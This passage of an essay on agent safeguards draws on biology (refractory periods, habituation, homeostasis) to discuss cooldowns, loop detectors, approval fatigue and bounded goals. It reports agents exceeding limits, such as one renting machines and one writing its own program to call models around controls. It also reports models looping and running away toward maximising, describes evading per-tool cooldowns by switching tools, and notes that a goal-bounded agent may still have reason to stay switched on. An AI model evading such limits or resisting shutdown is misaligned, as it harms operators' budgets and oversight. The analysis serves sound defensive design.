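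| | d-sotalol | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,549 | 1,572 |
| Deaths | 78 | 48 |
| Mortality | 5.0% | 3.1% |

The relative risk of death was 1.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 2.36. About one extra patient died for every 50 treated. The increase came from deaths that the investigators presumed were caused by abnormal rhythms, which the drug was supposed to prevent.

How the drug killed people is less clear. Pratt, Camm and colleagues (1998), in *Mortality in the survival with oral D-sotalol (SWORD) trial*, concluded that very little objective data supported any specific mechanism. This included the obvious explanation, torsades de pointes, a dangerous rhythm that can arise when heart cells take too long to recover. They looked for the usual risk factors for torsades among the patients who had died. Women fared much worse on the drug, as one would expect with torsades,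 but most of the other risk factors did not predict harm.

The harm was greatest in patients whose heart attack was less recent and whose ejection fraction was 31 to 40%. Their risk of death on the drug was 7.9 times that on placebo. Only 0.5% of comparable patients on placebo died, so this group had little to gain from any drug.

The doses may have been part of the problem. Doctors doubled a patient's dose if the QT interval (the time the heart's main chambers take to fire and recover), corrected for heart rate, stayed below 520 milliseconds, and they kept patients on the higher dose up to 560. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* calls such prolongation inconceivable in a modern trial. Sotalol, which is half d-sotalol, also has a stronger effect at slow heart rates than at fast ones, according to *Pharmacologic Management for Ventricular Arrhythmias*,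 but a drug meant to stop a racing heart should do the opposite.

Lengthening the refractory period does not always do harm. *Novel Anti-arrhythmic Medications in the Treatment of Atrial Fibrillation* describes a 1999 trial in which dofetilide, another class III drug, reduced hospital admissions for worsening heart failure. A pooled analysis in *Effect of dofetilide on survival in patients with supraventricular arrhythmias* gave reassuring results on survival.

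I think SWORD is a warning about how to test an agent's cooldown, though it can't show how long the cooldown should be. The drug had the intended effect on recovery time, but more patients died. A developer who lengthens a cooldown will see fewer actions per hour, but can't tell from that number alone whether the agent finished its work or did less damage.

### Cooldowns in working agents

Few developers have published results with and without a cooldown. *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026) comes closest to doing so, with an agent that tries to detect when it is stuck. Kadu and Krishnan tested the agent on ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation.

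After each step, a language model scores the agent's progress from 0 to 10. Every three steps, a fast process revises the agent's written instructions based on recent steps. If five scores in a row fall below 4, a slow process diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new plan. A five-step cooldown follows, during which the agent keeps acting but neither process may revise the instructions.

In one run, the agent had to heat a tomato and kept trying to use the stove, which doesn't work in ALFWorld. The slow process identified the mistake at step 5 and planned to use the microwave. Without a cooldown, the fast process would have run again at step 6 and used steps 4 to 6, two of which were from the failed stove attempts. With the cooldown, the agent carried out the plan without interruption and finished the task.

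Kadu and Krishnan report that this interference occurred in pilot runs with no cooldown, when the fast process responded to low scores by pulling the agent back toward the approach that had failed. They also tried a ten-step cooldown and judged it too long, but they give no success rates for the different lengths. Their full system raised GPT-5's success rate from 46.3% to 88.1%, but that gain comes from both processes and their other additions combined, so it doesn't show how much the cooldown contributed.

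Some indirect evidence suggests that badly timed pauses hurt performance. When three low scores were enough to trigger the slow process, success fell from 88.1% to 84.3%. Kadu and Krishnan attribute this to needless diagnoses, each of which used about five model calls and suspended the fast process for five steps. The experiment doesn't separate the harm done by the diagnoses from the harm done by the pauses.

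This cooldown limits how often the agent changes its mind, not how often it acts. The agent waits because the results of a change take time to appear, much as they do with the server that takes 90 seconds to restart. The cooldown would do little to reduce a bill, because the agent can make as many tool calls during the pause as before.

A cooldown can also apply to what an agent recommends. *State-Grounded Conditioning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed agent that coaches players of a competitive game. The agent tended to keep steering players toward the same recommendation. The paper's scheduler removes any recommendation still cooling down and never allows the same one in two consecutive turns. It then chooses at random among the rest, or gives no guidance if none remain.

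In a test on 200 sessions, adding the component that contains this scheduler raised the share of sessions with no incorrect or misdirected reply from 56.5% to 83.5%. That component also uses the conversation history in other ways, and Liu and colleagues did not test the cooldown separately. The cooldown mostly makes the agent choose something else and hardly slows it down.

### Cooldowns, backoff and debouncing

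Exponential backoff is a waiting rule that is easy to confuse with a cooldown. The wait doubles after each failure and returns to its starting value after a success. Suppose a call fails instantly every time. With a fixed 3-second cooldown, an agent can try it 1,200 times in an hour. With backoff that starts at 3 seconds, the agent waits 3, 6, 12, then 24 seconds and so on, and makes only 11 attempts in the first hour.

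Backoff is clearly the better rule for a permanent fault, as long as the software recognises the failure. It does nothing about an agent that keeps succeeding at something useless. Its waits can also grow so long that the agent is still waiting after the service recovers, so developers usually set a maximum wait.

Debouncing means waiting until requests have stopped for a set time before acting on them. If an agent saves a file twelve times in ten seconds, a debounced test runner runs the tests once, after the last save. Unlike a cooldown, the wait restarts with every new request.

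Physicists know the same distinction from particle detectors, which cannot register a new particle for a short time after each one they record. *Fundamental Bounds and Efficient Estimation for Dead-Time-Constrained Event Detection* (2026) notes that this dead time is the counterpart of a neuron's refractory period. In some detectors it has a fixed length, and the formula above applies. In others, such as Geiger-Müller tubes, each particle that arrives during the dead time extends it. *Multiple hits in wire chambers and other particle detectors* (2007) derives the rate for these:

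r = λe^(−λτ)

This is also the rate at which a debounced tool would act on random requests. With τ at 3 seconds, the two rules compare as follows:

| Requests per minute | Actions per minute with a cooldown | Actions per minute with debouncing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 13 | 5.4 |
| 200 | 18 | 0.009 |

At two requests per minute, the cooldown and debouncing are indistinguishable. At 200, the cooldown lets the agent act every few seconds, while debouncing lets it act about once every two hours. Debouncing can therefore nearly stop a runaway agent, but if several agents share the tool, one runaway would block it for all of them. It suits work like running tests, where one action can stand in for many requests. Because the two rules look the same under light use, it takes a test under heavy load to show which one a limiter uses.

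### A relative phase for agents

All of these rules ignore how good the reason for the next action is. The relative refractory period suggests an alternative, in which the agent may act again soon but needs stronger evidence to do so. Suppose that something scores each request from 0 to 10 for evidence that the action will help, and that the score needed t seconds after the last action is

threshold = 4 + 6e^(−t/60)

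The threshold is 10 immediately after an action and falls toward 4 over the next few minutes. A retry that follows a real change, such as a corrected file, might score 8 and could go ahead after 24 seconds. A retry with weaker grounds that scored 5 would have to wait 108 seconds. An identical retry that scored 3 would never go through, whereas a cooldown would allow it every time the timer ran out.

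A rule like this could also let urgent corrections through. A long cooldown on infrastructure commands would have slowed the DN42 agent's renting of machines, but right after each rental it would also have blocked the command to shut them down. Commands that stop, cancel or undo something should probably be exempt from any cooldown, unless repeating them is itself harmful.

Scoring an agent's requests is difficult because the scorer must judge whether they are right, whereas a neuron only responds to the strength of an input. If the model scores its own requests, it will approve mistaken ones when it is confident in them. A separate scorer also makes mistakes. The one Kadu and Krishnan used gave undeserved credit in about 3% of roughly 8,000 calls. If such errors were independent, an agent that made 1,000 useless attempts would get about 30 through. Checks that need no judgement, such as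 whether the file has changed since the last attempt, seem a safer place to start.

Neither of the published agents above has a relative phase, and the numbers in this example are only an illustration.

### When the agent switches to another tool

Suppose the accounting agent's formatting tool has a 3-second cooldown, but the agent can also change the record through a database command, a script or a second formatting service. If each of these four tools has its own 3-second cooldown, the agent can rotate among them and make 80 attempts per minute instead of 20. In general, k interchangeable tools, each with cooldown τ, raise the maximum rate of attempts from 1/τ to k/τ.

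But banning the switch would be a mistake. The agent with the tomato succeeded because it switched from the stove to the microwave, and the coaching agent's cooldown exists to make it recommend something different. Pausing every tool would also stop the accounting agent from reading the record to find out what was wrong with it.

A better rule applies the cooldown to what the action affects. If the limit is on writes to one ledger record, all four tools share the same 20 attempts per minute, and the agent can still read the record or work on another one. For purchases, the cooldown could apply to the payment card, and for messages, to the recipient. This is closer to how a neuron works, since inputs from many cells all act through the same sodium channels.

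A cooldown works only if every route to the restricted action passes through the point where the software enforces it, so sub-agents would have to share the timer. A cooldown inside Codex would not have restrained the agent that wrote its own program to call the models, and one on the OpenAI account would not have covered any calls to Google's models. Keeping the API keys from such an agent matters more than the length of the cooldown.

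## Habituation and the detection of repeated actions

In habituation, a response weakens with repetition and recovers after a break. The closest counterpart in an agent is the loop detector. A cooldown works differently because it treats an agent's hundredth identical attempt the same as its second.

### How biologists recognise habituation

*Mimosa*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaflets when something touches them. Folding interferes with photosynthesis, and in rain the plant reopens its leaflets even though drops keep hitting them. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts when something disturbs it. This interrupts its feeding, but it resumes feeding if the disturbances are mild and continue. *Habituation as optimal filtering* explains both cases by what the organism loses in a false alarm, since a defensive response is worth making only if the stimulus is a real threat.

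Plants, single cells and animals habituate through very different mechanisms, so researchers define habituation by a list of behaviours called hallmarks. Thompson and Spencer published the first list in 1966. Specialists met in August 2007 to revise it, and *Habituation revisited* (Rankin et al., 2009) substantially changed only a few entries and added one on long-term habituation, for a total of ten. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) treats only two of the ten as essential: the response declines as the stimulus is repeated, and it recovers when the stimulus stops.

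According to *Habituation to pain*, older writers often called the same decline "adaptation" or "fatigue". Rankin and colleagues' definition excludes declines caused by tired muscles or dulled senses. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* distinguishes habituation from fatigue by its reversibility, but a tired muscle also recovers with rest.

Changing the stimulus is a better test. Mealworm pupae contract their abdomens in response to light or vibration. In *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae*, the contractions declined with repetition and increased again when the experimenters changed the stimulus, so muscle fatigue could not explain the decline. To rule out dulled senses, an experimenter can present a strong second stimulus and then return to the first one. If the response to the first stimulus recovers, the sense organ was working all along.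 This recovery is called dishabituation and is another hallmark of habituation.

The distinction between fatigue and habituation also applies to agents. A budget that runs out resembles fatigue because it stops every action, whereas a loop detector should resemble habituation by restraining only the repeated action.

The parallel with reflexes is imperfect because an agent in a retry loop causes its own next error message, while raindrops hit a plant regardless of what it does. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* covers a closer case, in which an animal's actions earn it a reward. It predicts that the animal will respond less as the same reward is repeated over a session, and that the decline will be greater if rewards are available every 10 seconds than every 100.

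### A minimal model

The simplest systems an engineer might try are linear and time-invariant. In a linear system, the response to two inputs is the sum of the responses to each one alone. In a time-invariant system, delaying an input by an hour only delays the response by an hour. Smart and colleagues show that a system with both properties cannot habituate if its output is never negative.

Suppose the response to a single pulse peaks at 1 and has faded to 0.2 when the next pulse arrives. In a linear system, the second response peaks at 1 plus the leftover 0.2, or 1.2. Since the leftover can't be negative, the second response can't be smaller than the first. An agent can't take a negative number of actions either, so a limiter that habituates needs something nonlinear, such as a threshold or a division.

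The minimal model that Smart and colleagues build has a memory, x, which rises with the input, u, and fades by itself. The response, y, shrinks as the memory grows:

x′ = βu − αx

y = u / (1 + x^N)

Here x′ is the rate at which the memory changes, β sets how much the input adds to it, α sets how fast it fades, and N sets how sharply the response falls. The response equals the input when the memory is empty.

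A version with separate events is easier to follow. Each event has a strength of 1 and adds 1 to the memory after the system responds. The memory halves before the next event, and N is 1.

| Event | Memory when it arrives | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3rd | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 4th | 0.875 | 0.53 |
| After many | 1 | 0.5 |

The memory levels off at 1 because each event then raises it to 2 and halving returns it to 1. If the next three events don't occur, the memory drops to 0.125, and the response to the fourth is 0.89.

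If a limiter had used this rule to set the share of repeated calls it lets through, about 7,500 of the accounting agent's 15,000 calls would still have gone ahead, costing about $25,000. If each event added 9 to the memory instead of 1, the response would level off at 0.1 and 1,500 calls would still go ahead, because this kind of habituation slows a loop but doesn't end it.

Smart and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts the memory from the input and cuts the result off at zero, so the response can disappear completely. A loop detector needs either a cut-off like this or a hard limit on the total to back it up.

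Control engineers use "adaptation" in another sense, to mean that an output returns to its usual level even though the input has changed permanently. Smart and colleagues show that a system can adapt in this sense without habituating, or habituate without adapting. Under a constant input, the minimal model's response generally settles above zero.

### What the hallmarks suggest for a loop detector

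| Hallmark | In organisms | In a loop detector |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus specificity | A different stimulus still gets a response | It matches the tool and its arguments, so other actions stay free |
| Spontaneous recovery | The response returns after a rest | Old repeats expire |
| Dishabituation | Another stimulus, usually a strong one, restores the response | New evidence, such as an edited file, resets the count |
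| Potentiation | After several rounds of decline and recovery, the response declines faster | A loop that comes back trips the detector sooner |
| Subliminal accumulation | Repetition after the response has levelled off can delay recovery | Blocked attempts still count |
| Intensity sensitivity | Strong stimuli may cause no visible decline | It never damps alarms |

In the minimal model, the response to a strong event fades more than the response to a weak one, which is the reverse of real habituation. Suppose an alarm has a strength of 4 and adds 4 to the memory each time. The memory climbs to 4, and the response falls from 4 to 0.8, a fifth of its first value, whereas the response to the weak event fell only to half. Smart and colleagues correct this by passing the input through a gate before it reaches the memory. With one of their gates, 2u/(1 + u²), the alarm adds only 0.47 each time,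 and the response levels off at 68% of its first value.

Even 68% is too low if the alarm is an agent's warning that a disk is failing. A third identical warning probably means that nobody has acted on the first two. A detector that counts repeated messages should therefore exempt alarms, or send them to someone else after a few repeats.

### Whether language models habituate by themselves

A record of a failed tool call in a model's input can make the model more likely to repeat the call, which increases the need for loop detectors. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how likely six small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, were to write a particular faulty tool call before and after their input included a record of that call failing. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. It rose further when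 the record showed the same call failing two or three times, whereas a habituating system would become less likely to repeat the call.

About 83% of the effect came from the presence of the call's text, which the models tended to copy. The error message made little difference, even when Gumaan added a hint about how to correct the call.

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the reverse in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They sampled the model's next action at 300 points from its recorded runs, with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

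The two results are more compatible than they appear. Gumaan chose the faulty calls in advance, so the models were unlikely to write them before those calls appeared in the record. Chen and colleagues removed calls that the model had chosen itself. Without the record, the model faced much the same situation and often made the same choice. Gumaan also saw this when a model with half a billion parameters chose its own actions on 24 tasks. Deleting each failed attempt from its history raised the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure from 31% to 80%.

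Developers often condense an agent's history to save space. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that need many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and 57.3% with a summarised one. Chen and colleagues count a run as looping if the agent repeats a call with the same arguments and gets the same result at least once. Looping runs also fail more often. With condensed histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, though a hard task could cause both the looping and the failure.

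Gumaan's more successful remedies kept a record of the failure but made it harder for the model to copy the text of the failed call. Replacing the failed call with a short description reduced exact repeats from 31% to 16%, although with only 24 tasks that difference could be due to chance. Preventing the model from writing the same text again reduced them to 8%. Neither remedy raised the number of tasks the model solved. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition, but the model solved more tasks with it, for reasons Gumaan could not identify.

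Chen and colleagues instead trained the model to prefer actions that broke a loop over actions that continued it, using pairs of actions from its own runs. The loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5. Task success hardly changed, at 25.9% compared with 25.1%, but it rose by about seven points on two larger models. The training was also selective, since 69.8% of the remaining repeated calls returned something new, up from 29.9%.

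They also tried a blocker that refused duplicate calls and returned the earlier result. In 71.3% of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker. After training, this fell to 13.6%. An external detector can stop an action without making the model less likely to propose it, so the agent keeps using tokens on proposals that the detector blocks. Training is closer to habituation in animals, although a trained model's restraint doesn't build up and fade with recent events.

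### Loop detectors in working agents

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, detects repeated tool calls. Its detector keeps fingerprints of the latest 20 tool calls and their arguments. If any fingerprint appears three times, the software skips the call and adds a warning to the conversation, telling the model to try something else. If the model makes the same call again after the warning, the software pauses and asks the user whether to allow it or break the loop. If the user allows it, the call goes through once, and then the detector is active again.

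The pause is there because models can ignore a warning but cannot continue past a halt. Bui added the detector after watching agents repeat actions such as trying to read a nonexistent file. Older limits on the number of steps caught this repetition too late.

The window of 20 calls is the detector's recovery period, and it also determines which loops can be detected. An agent that cycles through nine different calls makes the same call at steps 1, 10 and 19, so the detector catches it. If the agent cycles through ten, it makes the same call for the third time at step 21, when the first has already left the window, so it can continue indefinitely without being flagged. A longer window would catch this loop but would also flag more calls that the agent had good reason to repeat.

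*RADAgent* (2026) provides a little evidence on how well warnings work. It describes an agent that runs DNA-sequencing analyses with an open model, which tends to repeat a tool call instead of stopping when it has finished. When the software detects this, it prompts the model to write a summary. It sent this prompt 14 times in six sessions, and the prompt stopped the loop 12 times. The other two loops ran until they hit a cap on calls.

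Some of the 12 might have ended anyway. The developers also ran a controlled test, but it used simulated models, one that always stopped when nudged and one that never did, so it shows that the code works but not how real models respond. Still, 12 out of 14 is much better than Gumaan's results with an instruction not to repeat would suggest. One possible reason is that the nudge gives the model something else to do, while the instruction only tells it what not to do.

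### Actions that are nearly the same

Exact fingerprints miss small variations, such as a click two pixels to the left of the last one. The detector in *CANDID* (2026), which is for agents that operate a computer through its screen, treats clicks within a set distance of each other as the same click. It compares typed text in full, but for most other actions, such as scrolling, it records only the kind of action. It then looks for repeating patterns of two to four actions.

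Rules this loose produce false alarms. An agent that scrolls down ten times to read a long page is making progress, and clicks on two small buttons that sit close together may count as repeats of the same click. *CANDID* therefore adds a second stage, in which the model judges from the current screenshot and recent actions whether it is really in a loop, though this is the same model that proposed the repeated action.

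Software can also detect repetition by comparing meanings. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents that had no task and wrote themselves a note at the end of each cycle. The software converted the notes into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how similar they were. It issued a moderate warning above 70% similarity and a stronger one above 80%, but the agent could ignore both.

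Szeider's experiment does not show whether the warnings help, because they rarely appeared in the 18 runs, which lasted only ten cycles each. The warnings also rely on comparing the agent's descriptions of its work rather than its actions. An agent could describe the same failed purchase in ten different ways, or use similar words for ten useful steps. For actions with outside effects, it seems safer to detect repetition by checking whether the same thing is affected, as with a shared cooldown.

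### When repeating an action is right

An agent that checks every minute whether a ten-minute build has finished makes the same call ten times. OpenDev's detector would skip the third check because it ignores results. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a repeated call that returns something new doesn't count as a loop. They describe a similar rule in the software agent OpenHands, which treats an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row.

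Comparing results can cause false alarms and missed loops. An agent that checks a build nine times and gets "still running" each time looks stuck in a loop, although waiting is the right thing to do. A useless call can look productive if every error message includes a new timestamp or request number, so the software should strip out such details before it compares results. It could also offer a tool that returns only when the build has finished, so that the agent doesn't need to keep checking.

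Redoing finished work is sometimes the best response to an error. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) interrupted an agent with temporary faults, such as a timeout or a malformed reply. The agent either resumed from the failed step, with an error notice in its history, or restarted the task from the beginning with the tools reset. They measured the total energy used by all runs, including failed ones, and divided it by the number of runs that ended correctly.

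When the fault came at the second call, restarting used 22% less energy per success than resuming. Restarted runs ended correctly 112 times out of 120, and resumed runs 91 times. When the fault came about 70% of the way through, resuming used 24% less energy, because restarting discarded 670 to 760 joules of work, compared with 160 to 270 after the earlier fault.

A third method repeated only the interrupted turn, meaning the calls that serve one user message, and did well at both points. After a late tool error, it used more energy per run than resuming (1,295 joules versus 1,208) but succeeded in 27 of 30 runs instead of 24. It therefore used less energy per success (1,439 joules versus 1,510), though a difference this small could be chance.

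These figures come from one model with 30 billion parameters, running on one machine and doing tasks it could reliably do. Two other models also succeeded more often when they restarted after an early fault, but restarting didn't always save energy.

Restarting and the remedy that worked worst for Gumaan both erase the failure from the agent's history, but the failures had different causes. Panigrahy and colleagues' faults came from outside and had gone by the time the agent tried again, so the same actions could now succeed. Gumaan's failures came from the model's own mistakes, which it repeated when given the same history. Software that can tell a timeout from an invalid argument could use that difference to decide whether to restart the agent.

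A restart also repeats calls that a loop detector has already counted. If the detector keeps its fingerprints of those calls, it may block the recovery, so it should clear them at each restart, much as dishabituation restores a habituated response. But an agent with a permanent fault could then restart forever without triggering the detector. The software therefore needs a separate count of restarts that is not cleared when the agent restarts.

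### Habituation in the people who approve actions

OpenDev's last resort is to ask a person, and people habituate too. Someone who supervises a coding agent may see dozens of similar approval requests in a day, nearly all of them harmless, and start clicking "Allow" without reading them. Developers call this approval fatigue. If the cause is habituation, the name is misleading, because the approver may be wide awake and would notice an unusual message at once, but has stopped paying attention to the familiar requests.

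According to the hallmarks of habituation, responses decline fastest when a stimulus is weak and frequent, like a small prompt box with the same wording every time. A weekend off should restore some attention, but because of potentiation, attention would fall faster the following week. A redesigned prompt should help for a while. However, another of the ten hallmarks is that dishabituation weakens with repetition, so a developer who keeps changing the colours should expect each change to help less than the one before.

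If an approver's attention has fallen so far that they read only one prompt in ten, at random, an agent stuck in a loop will take an average of nine steps before anyone reads a request, even if it asks permission for every step.

Asking users for approval less often is probably the best remedy for habituation. OpenDev lets users grant a lasting permission for some commands and, in its planning mode, review a whole plan before the agent carries it out. A lasting permission removes many prompts for harmless commands, but it also lets a command run when it is a mistake. It therefore suits commands that the user can easily undo.

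Users are less likely to become habituated to the question about loops, because it appears only when an agent has repeated itself and carried on after a warning. It will stay rare only if the detector is accurate. If the question also appears whenever an agent waits for a build, users will get into the habit of pressing "Allow", and they may do the same when the loop is real.

These predictions come from studies of much simpler responses, and approving a command involves more judgement than folding a leaf. Developers could test them by occasionally inserting a request that a careful approver should refuse and that the software will never carry out. If habituation is the problem, people will catch fewer of these requests as the daily number of ordinary prompts rises, and more after a break.

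## Set points and agents that stop when they have enough

A loop detector can block a repeated action without removing the goal behind it. When Chen and colleagues blocked duplicate calls, their model kept proposing them in most tasks. An animal that has eaten enough stops without being blocked, because its hunger has faded. Some researchers want to build agents with goals that can be satisfied in the same way.

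### Reward as a fall in drive

In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces a drive such as hunger or thirst. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin later turned the idea into a rule for reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring more reward. As Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, summarise the model, the drive D is a measure of how far the body's state is from its set point, and the reward for an action is proportional to the fall in drive that follows it:

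reward = β (D before − D after)

Suppose an animal's energy level is 7, its set point is 10, each bite raises the level by 1, and the scaling constant β is 1.

| Bite | Level afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2nd | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3rd | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4th | 11 | 1 | −1 |

An animal that has learned these rewards stops after three bites, even though no rule forbids a fourth, because the fourth bite brings a penalty as large as the reward for the third.

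The rule also removes a way to cheat. If a company rewards a coding agent for every bug it fixes, the agent can get more reward by introducing bugs and then fixing them. Under drive reduction, introducing a bug raises the drive and reduces the agent's total reward by 1, and fixing it adds 1 back, so the agent gains nothing.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body near the set point. The proof needs discounting, which means that a reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ of the same reward now. When the rewards for every step are added up, most of the terms combine, leaving

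total reward = β [D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)]

D₀ is the drive at the start, which the agent cannot change, so it can raise the total only by reducing the later drives, and doing so early. With γ at 0.9, the animal in the table gets a total of 3 − 0.1 × (2 + 0.9) = 2.71 from its three bites. If it waits one step before starting, it gets 2.44. Without discounting, γ is 1, the second term disappears, and the total depends only on the first and last states. An animal that starved for a week before eating would then get the same total as one that ate immediately, provided both started and ended in the same states.

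An agent also needs to know how much it already has. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) treat homeostasis as keeping an agent's total reward near a target. They add a running total, called the stock, to what the agent observes. Without it, the agent might not be able to tell whether to collect more or stop, because the two situations can look identical. The designer can also choose the stock's starting value, for example by starting it at −5 and training the agent to finish at zero if the desired score is 5.

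The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, tried this on the video game Pong. They trained a single agent that could reach various chosen scores within a range, whereas an ordinary game-playing agent would always try to win by as much as possible. So reinforcement learning can produce an agent that aims for a set amount, at least in a game that keeps an exact score.

### Why several bounded goals might bring an agent to rest

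Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, argues that AI agents should have many goals like this. Organisms don't maximise one quantity forever. Too much food or heat harms them as surely as too little, and the excess undermines the same need they were trying to meet. Much of the writing on AI risk is about an agent that does maximise one quantity forever, such as the "paperclip maximiser", which turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

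Pihlakas would therefore penalise an agent for being above or below each target and add up the squares of the errors. Suppose an agent is 4 units short of food and 1 unit short of water, and can gain one unit of either. If the drive is the plain sum of the shortfalls, both choices reduce it by 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. With squares, a unit of food reduces the drive from 17 to 10, while a unit of water reduces it only to 16. The agent therefore seeks food until the two needs are about equal, and it can't make up for badly neglecting one need by doing very well on another.

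Once every quantity is within its range, the agent gains nothing from further action, so it rests. Pihlakas expects this to make the agent safer, and also expects the agent to be easier to interrupt because it has less at stake in any one goal. The claim about interruption seems weaker. An animal that is full now will be hungry tomorrow, and similarly, an agent that must keep a quantity near its target next month has some reason to stay switched on until then, more than an agent whose task ends at delivery.

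Everything also depends on which needs the designer includes. Yoshida and Man simulated two agents, of which only one, the possessor, could reach food. On each step it could eat or pass food to its partner. Either agent's energy could drop from high to low with a 10% chance per step, and the run ended if an agent went without food for too long. When the possessor's reward depended only on its own energy, it rarely passed any food. Letting it observe its partner's energy made almost no difference. It learned to share only when its own drive included half of its partner's:

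D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

When the agent could also observe its partner's energy, it passed food mainly when that energy was low. The same pattern held in two larger simulated worlds where the agents could move.

These were small, purpose-built agents, but the result suggests caution about relying on budgets. Showing an agent how much of its operator's money remains is like letting the possessor observe its partner. If training never penalized the agent for overspending, the figure may have little effect on what it does.

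### Language models with bounded goals

Most current agents run on language models that were not trained to reduce a drive, so developers can only describe the targets to them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether a description is enough, using two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

Each model attempted four tasks ten times each. Each task is a simulation that runs for 100 steps. At every step the model receives the rules, the full history of its actions and rewards, and the current state, and answers with one or two whole numbers.

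| Task | What the model should do | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|
| One bounded quantity | Keep it near a target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two bounded quantities | Keep both near their targets | Both models tended to push one far above its target |
| Two growing totals | Split up to 10 units per step evenly | Both models tended to put everything into one total |
| A renewable food supply | Harvest steadily without running it down | GPT-4o mini took too little, and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

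In the tasks with bounded quantities, the model chooses how much to add at each step, and a random change follows. These changes lower the level by about one unit per step on average, so the model should add about one unit per step. It earns one point for each unit it adds. If the level is more than 10 units from the target, the model also loses 10 points for every unit of that distance. The simulation reports these scores separately, without adding them up.

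In one trial with two quantities, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second one at almost every step and ended 227 above the target. In another trial, the model added 15 units at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units to a quantity already more than 10,000 above its target. It gained 325 points for that step and lost about 110,000.

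Awarding a point for each unit added makes the test slightly less clear, because it rewards consumption for its own sake, which drive reduction never does. This reward would justify keeping the level near the top of the permitted band, but not leaving the band.

The growing totals have no target, but each extra unit earns less as its total rises, and uneven totals incur a penalty. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its units sensibly for a few steps, then put all 10 into the first total from step 11 to the end, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the task's formula, the last 10 units earned 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 in the other total, and by then the penalty for imbalance was 460 points per step. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions improved results but did not eliminate the problem. In one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini still put everything into one total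 from step 6 onwards.

GPT-4o mini showed a milder pattern when harvesting from the food supply. It repeatedly harvested 2, 3, then 4 units for dozens of steps, even after the supply had reached its maximum of 20. At that level, the supply regrows fast enough for the model to take 5 units every step indefinitely.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often the models failed. They read the logs by hand and selected examples to illustrate each kind of failure, and ten trials per model would give only a rough failure rate. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that some trials succeeded to the end, but that models usually did not recover once they began to act like runaway optimisers. Newer models may well do better.

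It is also unclear why the models failed. One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer is that language models fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, perhaps because their training adds different kinds of reward together linearly. Another is that the models copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The second explanation fits the series 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 rather well, because text predictors are good at continuing a series. It also fits Gumaan's finding that models copy failed calls from their own records.

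Withholding the earlier turns could help separate the two possible causes. The tasks don't require any history, since the current level and the target are enough to choose a sensible number. If the runaways stopped without the earlier turns, copying would be the more likely cause.

The proportional rule for body temperature, u = K(r − y), would also have avoided this runaway. With K = 1 and negative results set to zero, the rule adds whatever is missing, and adds nothing when the level is above the target. A developer who knows the target and can measure the level has little reason to ask a language model to do this arithmetic a hundred times in a row.

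### A healthy frequency for repeated actions

Many actions have no obvious target level. Sending a customer one reminder can be useful and sending ten in a day is harassment, but there is no stock of reminders to keep at a fixed number. Henry (2025), in *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, proposes a way to work out how often an agent should repeat such an action.

Hormesis is a pattern in which a low dose helps and a high dose harms. Henry cites an analysis of 12 observational studies in which drinking up to 600 millilitres of coffee a day was associated with a lower risk of depression, and drinking more with a higher risk. The example illustrates the shape of the curve, though such studies can't show that coffee caused the difference.

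Henry uses the opponent-process theory of the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit to explain how frequency can produce this shape. In this theory, a pleasant event causes a short burst of enjoyment, followed by a weaker but longer unpleasant after-effect. If the event recurs before the after-effect has faded, the after-effects add up.

Henry simulates this with equations from drug dosing. A simpler version shows the idea. Suppose that an action is worth 10 points minus whatever remains of earlier after-effects, that each action adds 6 to the after-effect, and that the after-effect halves every hour. If the agent repeats the action at a regular interval for long enough, the values settle as follows:

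| Interval | After-effect still present | Value of each action | Value per hour |
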